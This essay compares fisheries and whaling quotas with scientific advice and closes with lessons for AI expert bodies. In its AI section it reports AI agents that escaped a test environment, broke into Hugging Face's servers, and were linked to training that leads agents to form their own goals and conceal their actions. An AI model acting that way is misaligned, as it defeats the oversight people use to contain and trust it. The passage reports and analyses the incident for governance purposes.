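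It is also hard to say which governments pushed for the higher quotas. Carpenter and colleagues suspect those that gained most, but each country gets a fixed share of every TAC, so it gains from an increase whether or not it asked for one. Two of the four researchers worked for the New Economics Foundation, a London think tank that campaigned on overfishing. The last of its yearly briefings, *Landing the blame* (2020), still accused ministers of consistently exceeding the advice.

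### The United Kingdom's official assessments

Since leaving the EU, the UK has negotiated its own catch limits, and government scientists check each year's results against ICES advice. In *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, Gilmour and Bell (2026) scored 79 of these limits that can be tracked over time. For 2026, 31 passed, 46 failed and two lacked the data to be scored. From 2020 to 2025, the number of passes each year was 27, 26, 27, 32, 36 and 36.

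The campaign group Blue Marine Foundation's *Against the evidence the UK continues to overfish its own waters* says that quotas exceeded the advice in 58% of cases, but that figure is the overall failure rate and includes TACs that governments set within the advice. Gilmour and Bell first check whether a TAC is above the advice, and 26 of the 79, or a third, failed that check. Where the area a TAC covers does not match the area of the stock, they also check whether catches have repeatedly exceeded the advice and whether the countries have agreed how to share the fish. Another 20 failed there. Two of those 20, for blue whiting and a herring stock, are also overruns, because governments agreed on a total and then declared national quotas that add up to more.

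The drop from 36 passes to 31 is also less serious than it looks. Seven TACs went from pass to fail, and two went from fail to pass. Of the seven, only the megrim TAC failed because governments set it too high. The three for ling failed because of catches in 2022 to 2024. The other three, for sole and a species of ray, failed because of new clauses that let boats take a small part of a quota in a neighbouring area.

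All six cod TACs were above the advice, but none of the five plaice TACs were. Cod stocks in these waters are badly depleted, and crews fishing for haddock or whiting catch cod as well. If ministers set the cod quota at zero and enforced it, they might have to close the other fisheries too. The government told the UK Parliament that it had gone above ICES's headline advice for 18 stocks in its talks with the EU, including some where the quota covers only accidental catches. Accidental catch is a better reason than most for exceeding advice, since the cod will die in the nets whatever the quota is, but it can also become a standing excuse. All six cod TACs, including the one for the North Sea, exceeded the advice in at least six of the seven years.

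TACs for stocks on which ICES has good data passed more often (28 of 59) than those for which it uses its cautious rules for poorly known stocks (3 of 20). That fits Heazle's argument that uncertainty makes it easier for governments to ignore advice, though several of the poorly known stocks are deep-sea fish that boats from many countries catch. The UK negotiates five of the 79 TACs with a wider group of countries: mackerel, blue whiting, herring and, through a regional fisheries commission, two kinds of redfish. None of the five has passed in any year since 2020.

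### What the counts miss

Comparing quotas with advice only detects cases where managers exceeded what scientists recommended. It would not flag Canada's 1988 cod quota, which was based on mistaken advice. Quotas also appear closer to the advice when scientists soften it. The 1991 cod quota was 90% above the F0.1 catch, but only 12% above the highest option the scientists listed.

The counts also leave out catches above the quota. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) shows how much this can matter. The figures are in thousands of tonnes, and the 2025 catch is a forecast.

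| Year | Advice | Quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 545 | 532 | 661 |
| 2008 | 349–456 | 458 | 635 |
| 2012 | 586–639 | 927 | 900 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 |

Counting how often quotas exceed the advice can understate or overstate how far catches exceed it. In 2004 governments set the quota below the advice, but the catch was 21% above the advice. The quota did not cover some international waters, and crews discarded about 20,000 tonnes. From 2010 the governments no longer agreed on a total, and most of the excess came from the quotas themselves. In 2023 the quotas together exceeded the advice by 52%, while the catch exceeded it by 35%.

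The share of quotas found to exceed advice also depends on the scoring rules. When ICES gave a range, Carpenter and colleagues compared the TAC with the middle of it. The 2007 mackerel quota of 502,000 tonnes was within ICES's range of 390,000 to 509,000, but by that method it was 12% above the advice. In the British assessment, one TAC for sole failed because it may have been 36 tonnes too high, and it counts as much as the mackerel TAC, which was more than 120,000 tonnes above the advice.

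### Mackerel in 2025 and 2026

Mackerel migrate through the waters of the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. These six have not agreed on how to divide the catch, so each sets its own quota, much as the whaling countries did when they could not agree on shares. From 2018 to 2024 their fleets caught 7.0 million tonnes, while the scientific advice for those years totalled 5.4 million.

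In September 2025 ICES cut its advised catch for 2026 by 70%, to 174,357 tonnes. It estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes. This was below Blim, its limit of 3.07 million tonnes, which is the smallest stock that has produced plenty of young fish in the past. The advised catch was the largest that would give the stock an even chance of being above Blim in 2027.

That December the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes, 71% above the headline advice. The EU based its quota on that advice. The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) defended the higher figure as a catch scenario consistent with maximum sustainable yield. The figure is among the scenarios ICES listed, some of which are shown below.

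| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | What it represents | Spawning stock in 2027 (million tonnes) | Chance of being below Blim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fishing | 3.22 | 39% |
| 174,357 | ICES's advice | 3.07 | 50% |
| 299,010 | The four governments' total | 2.96 | 57% |
| 435,390 | Full target rate of fishing | 2.85 | 65% |
| 755,143 | Same catch as 2025 | 2.59 | 79% |

ICES does not recommend every catch it lists here, and one of them is 25% larger than the 2025 catch. The 299,010-tonne option has a stronger basis than most because it comes from ICES's usual method for a depleted stock, which lowers the target rate of fishing in proportion to how far the stock has shrunk. ICES advised a smaller catch because even 299,010 tonnes would probably have left the stock below Blim.

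The scientists had disagreed about this last step. According to the Pelagic Advisory Council (2026), which represents people with an interest in EU fisheries for shoaling fish, the dispute was over how many young mackerel would join the stock. ICES's expert group based its forecast on the years since 2014, which led to a catch of 299,010 tonnes. It had considered using only the years since 2017, when fewer young fish appeared, but found no scientific justification for doing so. The group that drafted the final advice chose the later period anyway, citing new guidelines for stocks below Blim, and the figure fell to 174,357 tonnes.

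So the advice became stricter on its way to the governments, the opposite of what happened to the 1954 whaling advice. The Pelagic Advisory Council accepted the final number but thought the expert group should have decided the question, and complained that ICES hadn't published the guidelines before the drafting group met. A Scottish fishermen's leader, quoted by FiskerForum, called the assumptions "absurdly cautious". The drafting group had a reasonable case for caution, because young fish not yet counted would make up more than 40% of the 2027 spawning stock, and recent broods had been poor. Still, when the four governments overrode the published advice, their figure matched the view of ICES's own expert group, which makes it easier to defend than the 1989 cod quota.

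The catch is likely to exceed the scientific advice by even more than the agreed total did. In the *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the four governments took 79.45% of the total for themselves, or about 238,000 tonnes, which is 36% more than the advice for all countries combined. They also allowed one another to carry over up to 10% of a quota from the year before, or borrow up to 10% from the next. The Scottish Government expected all countries together to catch about 107.5% of the total, or 321,000 tonnes. According to NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026), the catch is now likely to reach about 400,000 tonnes, 2.3 times the advice.

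The four governments also asked ICES to test what would happen if catches were 10%, 20% or 30% above its advice every year. Even the highest of these figures is below the average excess since 2010, which was 39%.

### Why the mackerel advice doubled

On 30 September 2026 ICES advised a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, 102% more than for 2026. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) gives the new estimate of the spawning stock as 3.2 million tonnes. That is only 17% more than the estimate a year earlier, but it puts the stock just above the limit known as Blim. The Norwegian marine research institute says that crossing this limit has a large effect on the advice (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026).

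The advised rate of fishing roughly doubles because the extra cut for stocks below Blim no longer applies. With the limits ICES used in 2025, its usual method gives a fishing mortality (F) of about 0.15 for a stock of 3.2 million tonnes, while the advice for 2026 had implied an F of 0.07. The rate doubles even though the stock is still well short of the 4.1 million tonnes at which ICES would allow fishing at the full target rate.

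The governments can't take credit for the improvement, although Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish mackerel industry group, said it "vindicates" the way they had set the 2026 total. In 2025 ICES forecast a spawning stock of 2.75 million tonnes for 2026 if governments followed its advice, and 2.78 million if nobody fished. No quota for 2026 could have raised the stock to 3.2 million, so most of the difference must come from fish that the scientists had missed or underestimated. The summer survey supports this explanation. The *IESSNS survey report 2026 PRELIMINARY* (2026) records more mackerel than in 2025, when its index was the lowest in the series, and lists the fish hatched in 2024 among the most abundant age groups.

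Gatt has a stronger point about the advice. If the new estimate is right, the advice for 2026 was probably too low, and a figure closer to 299,010 would have been reasonable. But in December 2025 the governments could not have known that the next estimate would be higher. They accepted a greater risk to a stock that was already below its limit, and the fleets then caught well over the total the governments had agreed. The new advice is double the old, but it still calls for a cut of about 11% from the catch expected for 2026.

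Buyers are putting some pressure on the governments. Several European brands and retailers have begun switching to other fish, according to *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut* by the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries. In October 2026, a week after the new advice, supermarkets were still asking for a long-term solution for mackerel and herring (Sturgeon, 2026, *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*).

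### Northern cod since 2024

In June 2024 Canada ended its 1992 moratorium on commercial fishing for northern cod and set a total allowable catch of 18,000 tonnes. Officials at the Department of Fisheries and Oceans had recommended keeping the moratorium, according to internal documents that journalists later obtained. The government had already allowed a small inshore fishery, capped at about 13,000 tonnes the year before, so the reopening raised the limit by only about 5,000 tonnes. It also gave offshore trawlers a share of the catch again.

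The minister went against the department's recommendation, which is different from exceeding a catch that scientists had calculated. Whether to reopen a fishery is partly a policy question for the minister to decide.

In June 2026 the department upgraded the stock to "healthy" and raised the TAC to 59,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of the TAC in the late 1980s. The upgrade is good news, but it doesn't settle whether the 2024 decision was wise. The department classes a stock as critical, cautious or healthy by comparing its size with set thresholds, so a stock can move up because it has grown or because scientists have changed a threshold. Northern cod moved from critical to cautious in 2023 largely because scientists lowered the threshold between the two after adopting a new model with a longer run of data.

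## Bodies that bound themselves to advice, and a whaling ban that went beyond it

European ministers set about seven in ten of their quotas above scientific advice between 2001 and 2015. United States law now prohibits regional fishery councils from doing the same.

### The American ceiling

Eight regional councils draw up the rules for fishing in US federal waters. Their voting members come from federal and state agencies and from fishing and other sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils*. *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a review of American fisheries by the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, cites a survey in which more than 90% of council members believed their job was to represent a particular part of the fishing industry. The councils therefore closely resemble the Canadian committee of industry and government members that debated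 the 1991 cod quota.

In 2006 Congress limited the catches the councils can set. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, a council's annual catch limits may not exceed the "fishing level recommendations" of its Scientific and Statistical Committee.

*Setting an Annual Catch Limit*, from the federal agency NOAA Fisheries, describes the steps. The first is to calculate the overfishing limit, the catch that corresponds to the maximum sustainable yield. Suppose this is 1,000 tonnes. The scientific committee might recommend 850, in case it has overestimated the stock. The council can set the limit at 850, or at 800 if it expects boats to exceed the limit, but it can't choose 900, even to protect jobs.

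Overfishing has become less common since then. In American usage, overfishing means fishing at a higher rate than the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. NOAA Fisheries' *Ending Overfishing Through Annual Catch Limits* reports that 41 domestic stocks were on the government's overfishing list in 2007, and that only 11 of those were still on it by 2015. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* puts the full list, which includes later additions and stocks shared with other countries, at 23 stocks at the end of 2024. The number fell to 15 in the next annual report, the fewest ever, according to *Number of stocks on NOAA’s overfishing list drops to an all-time low* (Cooke, 2026).

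Grimm (2026), in *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data*, gives the success rate as 96% of US stocks. That figure appears to exclude stocks of unknown status, which made up 150 of the 522 the government tracked at the end of 2024. The ceiling also can't account for every improvement, because international commissions manage at least two of the eight stocks that came off the list in the latest report, Atlantic blue marlin and a Pacific silky shark.

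Depleted stocks have been slower to recover. At the end of 2024, 42 of 263 stocks of known size were "overfished", meaning too small to produce their maximum yield. Ocean Conservancy cites a government analysis in which 65% of stocks in rebuilding plans were flat or shrinking. Cod is again among the worst cases. In November 2026 the fisheries service found that all four Atlantic cod stocks off New England were overfished and that boats were still overfishing two of them, according to Headwaters Wire's *US fisheries service finds four Atlantic cod stocks overfished* (2026).

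A ceiling makes managers follow the scientists, so it gives no protection when the scientists are wrong. In 2008 scientists believed that cod in the Gulf of Maine were recovering well, but a new assessment three years later found far fewer fish. The same rule would have cut Canada's 1989 quota for northern cod almost in half, but it would not have changed the quotas of the mid-1980s, which allowed most of the excess catch.

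### Ways around the ceiling

People who want to catch more fish have looked for other ways to do so. Several southeastern states planned to use special federal permits to lengthen the recreational season for red snapper. Georgia's would have grown from a few days to two months. Ocean Conservancy warned that such permits could let catches far exceed the limit. A federal judge then blocked the plan, according to the Associated Press' *Fishermen prepared for the longest red snapper season in recent memory* (2026). Georgia withdrew its season but hoped to open one of 30 to 60 days in the autumn, according to Van Brimmer's *Red snapper season is a Georgia angler's dream* (2026). Canada's fisheries minister faced no comparable obstacle in 1989, because the F0.1 target was a policy, not a law.

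American courts have not fixed every weakness in the catch-limit system. One appeals court upheld a red snapper limit that doesn't cap the number of fish thrown back dead (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Red Snapper Management Plan*). Another agreed that one regional council's structure was unconstitutional but left the council's reduced limit for gag grouper in place (Law360's *11th Circ. Won't Toss Grouper Catch Limit Over Council Defect*).

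The ceiling also depends on someone doing the science and enforcing the result, so it can fail even if no council votes for a limit above the advice. The fisheries agency has lost nearly 550 of its roughly 3,000 staff since early 2025, and West Coast managers are removing 35 bottom-living stocks from federal management. Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) describes how the agency closed one fishery late, so that boats fished a long-depleted stock at an unsustainable rate for nearly a month.

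### Agreeing on a formula first

The American system still leaves scientists and councils to settle a catch limit for each stock. With a harvest control rule, governments agree on a formula before they know what catch it will allow.

Suppose a stock weighed 1,000,000 tonnes before fishing began. The rule might let fleets take 10% of the stock each year when it is above 400,000 tonnes and nothing when it is below 100,000 tonnes. Between those two levels, the percentage would rise in a straight line.

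| Stock (tonnes) | Share taken | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 10% | 50,000 |
| 250,000 | 5% | 12,500 |
| 80,000 | 0% | 0 |

When the stock halves from 500,000 to 250,000, the limit falls by three-quarters. A government that dislikes the result has to ask for a different formula, which would also apply in later years. Changing the formula is harder to defend than making a single exception in a bad year.

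Scientists can also test a formula before anyone uses it. They simulate many possible stocks, including some that breed slowly and some whose fleets lie about their catches, and run the formula on each for several simulated decades. They then choose a version that does reasonably well in nearly all of them. This gives some protection against mistaken advice, which a ceiling can't provide, although the formula can still fail because of a problem that nobody simulated.

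The best-known success is southern bluefin tuna, a valuable fish that Australia, Japan and several other members manage through a joint commission. In 2006 investigators compared Japanese market sales with reported catches and concluded that boats had probably exceeded their quotas for many years. Japan disputed the amount but accepted a cut in its quota from 6,065 to 3,000 tonnes. By 2011 scientists estimated that the spawning stock was about 5% of its unfished size.

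That year the commission adopted a formula designed to give a 70% chance of bringing the spawning stock back to 20% of its unfished size by 2035. The formula used the longline boats' catch rate and an aerial count of young tuna, and could change the catch limit by at most 3,000 tonnes every three years. It immediately allowed an increase from 9,449 to 12,449 tonnes, but the commission phased it in over three years. The limit reached 20,647 tonnes for 2024 to 2026. Scientists estimated that the spawning stock had reached 20% by 2020, fifteen years early, and 23% by 2023.

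The commission has followed its rule well, but through the 2024–2026 limits the rule had never required it to cut the catch. Governments find it easy to follow a formula that lets them catch more fish. The members made the painful cuts before 2011, when they had no formula, and they made the largest ones after the cheating came to light.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which has more than 50 members, treated its scientists in the 2000s much as the IWC had in 1963. The figures below are for bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean.

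| Season | Scientists' advice (tonnes) | Quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 15,000 or less | 29,500 |
| 2009 | 8,500–15,000 | 22,000 |
| 2010 | 8,500–15,000 | 13,500 |
| 2011 | Up to 13,500 | 12,900 |
| 2020 | Up to 36,000 | 36,000 |

The fleets also caught more than their quotas allowed. Scientists estimated from the number and size of the boats that the 2007 catch was about 61,000 tonnes, four times the advised amount. Three outside reviewers appointed by ICCAT reported that many people regarded its management of bluefin as "an international disgrace". One of them, Jean-Jacques Maguire, had chaired the committee that advised on northern cod.

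The threat of a trade ban was probably the main reason the quota came down. Japan bought most of the catch, so a ban on international trade would have ruined the business. In October 2009 Monaco proposed one under the treaty on trade in endangered species, and the next month ICCAT cut the 2010 quota it had already agreed from 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. Governments rejected Monaco's proposal in March 2010 by 68 votes to 20. ICCAT still lowered the quota slightly again that November, which suggests that the threat wasn't the only influence. But members may have feared a second proposal at the next trade conference, in 2013.

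Better monitoring made the lower quota easier to enforce. From 2008 every bluefin needed papers tracking it from the boat to the market. ICCAT also put observers on the large net boats and cut their season to a month. A government could now give up part of its catch with less fear that a competitor would secretly take it. That fear had made Japan insist on a high whaling limit in 1965.

The growth of the bluefin stock helps to explain why ICCAT kept following the scientific advice, which from 2014 allowed the quota to rise almost every year. It can't explain the cuts of 2009 and 2010, because scientists still thought the stock was badly depleted. The stock grew partly because the tuna that hatched in 2003 were unusually numerous and were reaching breeding age when the cuts began. By the time ICCAT adopted a harvest control rule for bluefin in 2022, the quota was already higher than it had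 been in 2007.

### What else changed at the same time

None of these cases isolates the effect of one institution. The 2006 US law introduced the scientific ceiling along with compulsory annual limits for nearly every stock and penalties for exceeding them, so any of the three could have caused the drop in overfishing. Stocks also leave the overfishing list when scientists revise their methods. The European Union had no such ceiling, yet its quotas also moved much closer to the advice in roughly the same period.

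The bodies that bind themselves to scientific advice may be the ones that were already willing to follow it. The council for Alaska kept its catch limits within its scientists' figures long before Congress required it. The other councils would hardly have needed the law if they had been equally willing, but Congress might not have passed it if they had been as unwilling as the whaling countries were in 1963.

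Timing also makes it hard to tell how much a strict rule helped. Governments tend to accept strict rules when a stock is near its lowest point, and some stocks would grow from there under almost any rule that reduced the catch. Pacific bluefin tuna reached a historic low in 2009, and international commissions then cut the catch. NOAA Fisheries reports that the stock recovered a decade ahead of schedule and much faster than scientists had expected. Lower catches surely helped, but conditions the scientists did not foresee must also have contributed.

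The red snapper case is better evidence that the ceiling works than the national totals, because officials wanted a longer season and a court stopped them. Harvest control rules will face their real test when one requires a deep cut in the catch of a fishery that employs many people.

### The whaling vote of 1982

The IWC had used a rule of this kind, the New Management Procedure, since 1975. By 1982, minke whales were the main species that commercial whalers could still hunt.

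In July 1982 the commissioners voted to set every commercial catch limit at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season in the Antarctic and 1986 for coastal whaling. The measure passed by 25 votes to 7, one more than the three-fourths majority it needed, with five abstentions. The Scientific Committee as a whole had not recommended a general halt. Some members wanted one because they distrusted the stock estimates, while others thought separate limits for each stock gave enough protection.

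The commissioners described the decision as a pause. The ban was to last until scientists completed an assessment of the world's whales in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Quits Whaling Panel to Protest Vote*. The cuts also began slowly. A speaker told a hearing of the U.S. Congress (1982) that the limits for 1983 were only about 2,000 whales below the existing 14,000 or so.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union used their right to object. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), Japan withdrew its objection but went on killing whales under a treaty exemption for research, and left the IWC in 2019. Iceland did not object in time, left in 1992, and rejoined ten years later with a retroactive objection. Japan, Iceland and Norway are the only countries that still hunt whales commercially.

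### The procedure that nobody in the IWC was allowed to use

While the ban was in force, the Scientific Committee spent years developing the Revised Management Procedure to replace the 1975 rule. It calculates a catch limit from past catches and surveys of living whales, so it does not need the ages or catch rates that had misled earlier scientists. The limit is zero for any stock below 54% of its size before whaling. Above that level, whalers can take some whales, but the catch is intended to be small enough for the stock to grow past 70%.

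The committee backed the procedure unanimously, but the commissioners declined to adopt it at their meeting in Kyoto in May 1993. They also endorsed the idea of a Southern Ocean sanctuary that would ban commercial whaling however many whales there were, though they left the final decision to the following year (Hansard (1993)).

Philip Hammond, a British scientist, resigned as the committee's chair. In The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, Hammond says that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". In his resignation letter, he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if the commissioners treated its unanimous advice "with contempt". Hammond is a strong witness because Britain was one of the leading opponents of whaling, and a British scientist had little to gain by siding with Norway and Japan.

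A year later the International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure but left the catch limits at zero, because governments first wanted to agree on a wider scheme that included inspection. In 1995 a British minister reported little progress on the scheme (Hansard 1995), and the talks stalled in 2006. Norway, which is exempt from the ban because it objected, has since set its own quotas using a version of the procedure with a less cautious setting than the committee's.

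### Whether politics overrode science again

The whaling states saw this as the reverse of 1963, with the IWC now rejecting scientific advice in order to be stricter. The treaty requires limits to be based on scientific findings, and the IWC had asked its scientists for a safe method of setting them, then put aside the one they produced. India Environment Portal's *Norway defies international ban on whaling* reports that in 1993 Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, said the decision undermined the IWC's credibility as a manager of natural resources. Japan complained that the commissioners had ignored a scientific report that found no reason to restrict whaling. Japan's complaint was overstated, because the new procedure was itself strict and would have kept many stocks closed to whaling.

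Supporters of the ban answered first that the science was less certain than it looked. A reader replying to Hammond in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate* objected that only the committee's own computer simulations showed that whaling could be sustainable. The committee's population estimates did turn out to be unreliable. In 1990 it put the number of Antarctic minke whales at about 760,000, and surveys over the following decade gave about 515,000. But doubt about the numbers is a better argument against the old rule than against the new procedure, because the scientists had designed the new one to work with poor estimates, and a lower count would have produced a lower catch limit.

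Past cheating is a stronger reason for caution. Soviet fleets had killed whales without reporting them, and no formula can protect whales from that. Holt doubts that anyone could regulate the industry effectively. The risk of cheating is a good argument for keeping the ban until inspection works, but it doesn't explain the vote in Kyoto. As Hammond pointed out at the time, adopting the procedure would not have lifted the ban. Governments would still have had to agree on inspectors and on whether whalers could kill humanely.

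The third argument is ethical. Holt lists the growing beliefs that commercial whaling is inherently cruel, that it meets no human need, and that whales belong to humanity as a whole if they belong to anyone. According to The Independent, the British government eventually declared itself morally opposed to any return of commercial whaling, the first time it had placed a whole order of animals off limits. A government that holds this view can accept all the scientists' figures and still vote for a catch limit of zero.

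Managers are entitled to choose the aim, as Gulland and Boerema argued, so a vote against whaling on moral grounds doesn't contradict the science. But the treaty's aim is to conserve whales so that the whaling industry can develop. Governments that had given up on that aim went on discussing inspection schemes and survey errors for years, though no scheme would have satisfied them. Campaigners have been more open about this. The Animal Welfare Institute (2022) and Wildlife and Countryside Link (2024) both urged governments to refuse even to restart the talks.

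Opponents of whaling, like harvesting interests, defeated scientific advice once they had the votes. Whalers lost income and some communities lost a traditional food, but governments could have reopened the hunt in any later year because the minke whales that had been spared were still in the sea, whereas nobody could restore the fin whales killed in 1963/64.

Changing the catch limit takes a three-fourths majority, so just over a quarter of the members voting can block a change. In the 1950s the whaling countries could use this rule to keep the limit at 15,000 units. Since 1986 the limit has been zero, and opponents of whaling can use the same rule to keep it there, whatever the Scientific Committee advises.

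## What the record suggests for expert bodies on AI

The IWC has a tested formula for catch limits that its members won't let it use. Expert bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) have no such formula, and hardly any of them advise an authority that could impose a limit.

The history of whaling and cod fishing can suggest where expert bodies on AI might fail, but not how likely they are to fail. Both cases are well known because the stocks collapsed, so they are a poor sample of expert advice in general. The count of EU quotas is a wider sample, but only of fishing. Where AI advisers face the same pressures as whaling and cod scientists did, it makes sense to check for the same failures. The parallels below are inferences from the whaling and fishing record, and the researchers and journalists named beside them supply only the facts about AI.

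### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. Under the founding resolution, the panel is to write a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it, so the panel describes risks without proposing limits. It works from existing research and can't compel a company to hand over data.

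In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), attributes the accident to neglected cybersecurity basics and, more seriously, to training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It recommends adapting practices from aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but no government or company has to reply.

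The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent of each other. The national institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government offices with their own technical staff. They test models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with companies.

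| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who holds the data | Does it recommend limits? | Who must answer its advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Mostly AI companies | No | Nobody |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair's team; governments nominate an advisory panel | Mostly AI companies | No | Nobody |
| National institutes | Their governments, as employers | AI companies, which share some of it | Safeguards for particular models, not general limits | Nobody |

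None of the three advises a body that sets binding limits on how capable AI may become, so their advice can't yet be overridden in the strict sense. A government can ignore the UN panel, but the panel hasn't recommended a numerical limit that a government could exceed.

The European Union comes closest to an exception. Its AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts who can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission can restrict the model, take it off the market or do nothing. If it left a model on sale after an alert, that would resemble setting a catch above scientific advice, although the experts would have issued a warning, not a limit.

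American companies have made promises instead. In September 2026 the leaders of several, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House on internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

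### An AI version of the climate panel

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran an AI company, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and governments approve the wording of its main summaries line by line. An AI panel that copied both practices would publish negotiated findings about models that companies had replaced long before. The UN's AI panel, by contrast, reports every year.

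Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Oweke thinks climate change and biodiversity show that a panel can balance these needs, and that panels which fail to do so lose their authority. The whaling record supports only part of this. The IWC's most credible advice came from three outsiders in 1963. Their credibility made the advice harder to dispute but no less costly to follow, and the commissioners set a limit roughly three times as high as the one advised.

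In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the definition of AI in the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026, which leaves out the people who develop and train it. Salvaggio argues that this apparent attempt at neutrality hides who is accountable and undermines the report's own statement that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm.

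If Salvaggio is right, 40 experts settled on a definition that offended nobody, much as the whaling scientists of the 1950s agreed that the catch was too high without saying what it should be. But the definition is weak evidence of softened advice, because nobody has shown that the panel held a stronger view and dropped it. The panel also said in its September brief that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", so the need for agreement has not stopped it from speaking plainly.

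### A limit measured in perplexity

The blue whale unit suggests that a limit set in one convenient unit will push an industry towards whatever the unit measures badly. Whalers did damage while staying within the limit by changing which species they killed. AI companies are now discussing a single unit of their own.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The model's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Developers average the loss over a test text that the model has not seen, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

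OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, which is a probability of about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

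Pachocki wants the companies to agree on common limits and not to cross the first one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The limits would use perplexity "and other measurements", but Pachocki gives no figure for the first limit and develops only perplexity in detail.

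Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomes the idea, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and lists three drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. A company can shift its measured loss by changing how it trains or tests. A cap on pretraining would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

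Figures for four OpenAI models clearly show the first drawback. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, takes these figures from Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the pattern doesn't depend on its index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved a great deal. The Antarctic catch, measured in blue whale units, was just as steady for years while the number of blue whales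 in it fell.

The blue whale unit failed because it lumped together species that needed separate limits, whereas perplexity fails because it omits part of what makes a model capable. The minke whale, which did not count towards any limit until 1972, may be a closer parallel to that omission.

The unit also differs between companies, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. A limit against training below 0.75 per token would stop only the second company.

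Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, as long as both companies used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside organisation could build such a shared test fairly easily.

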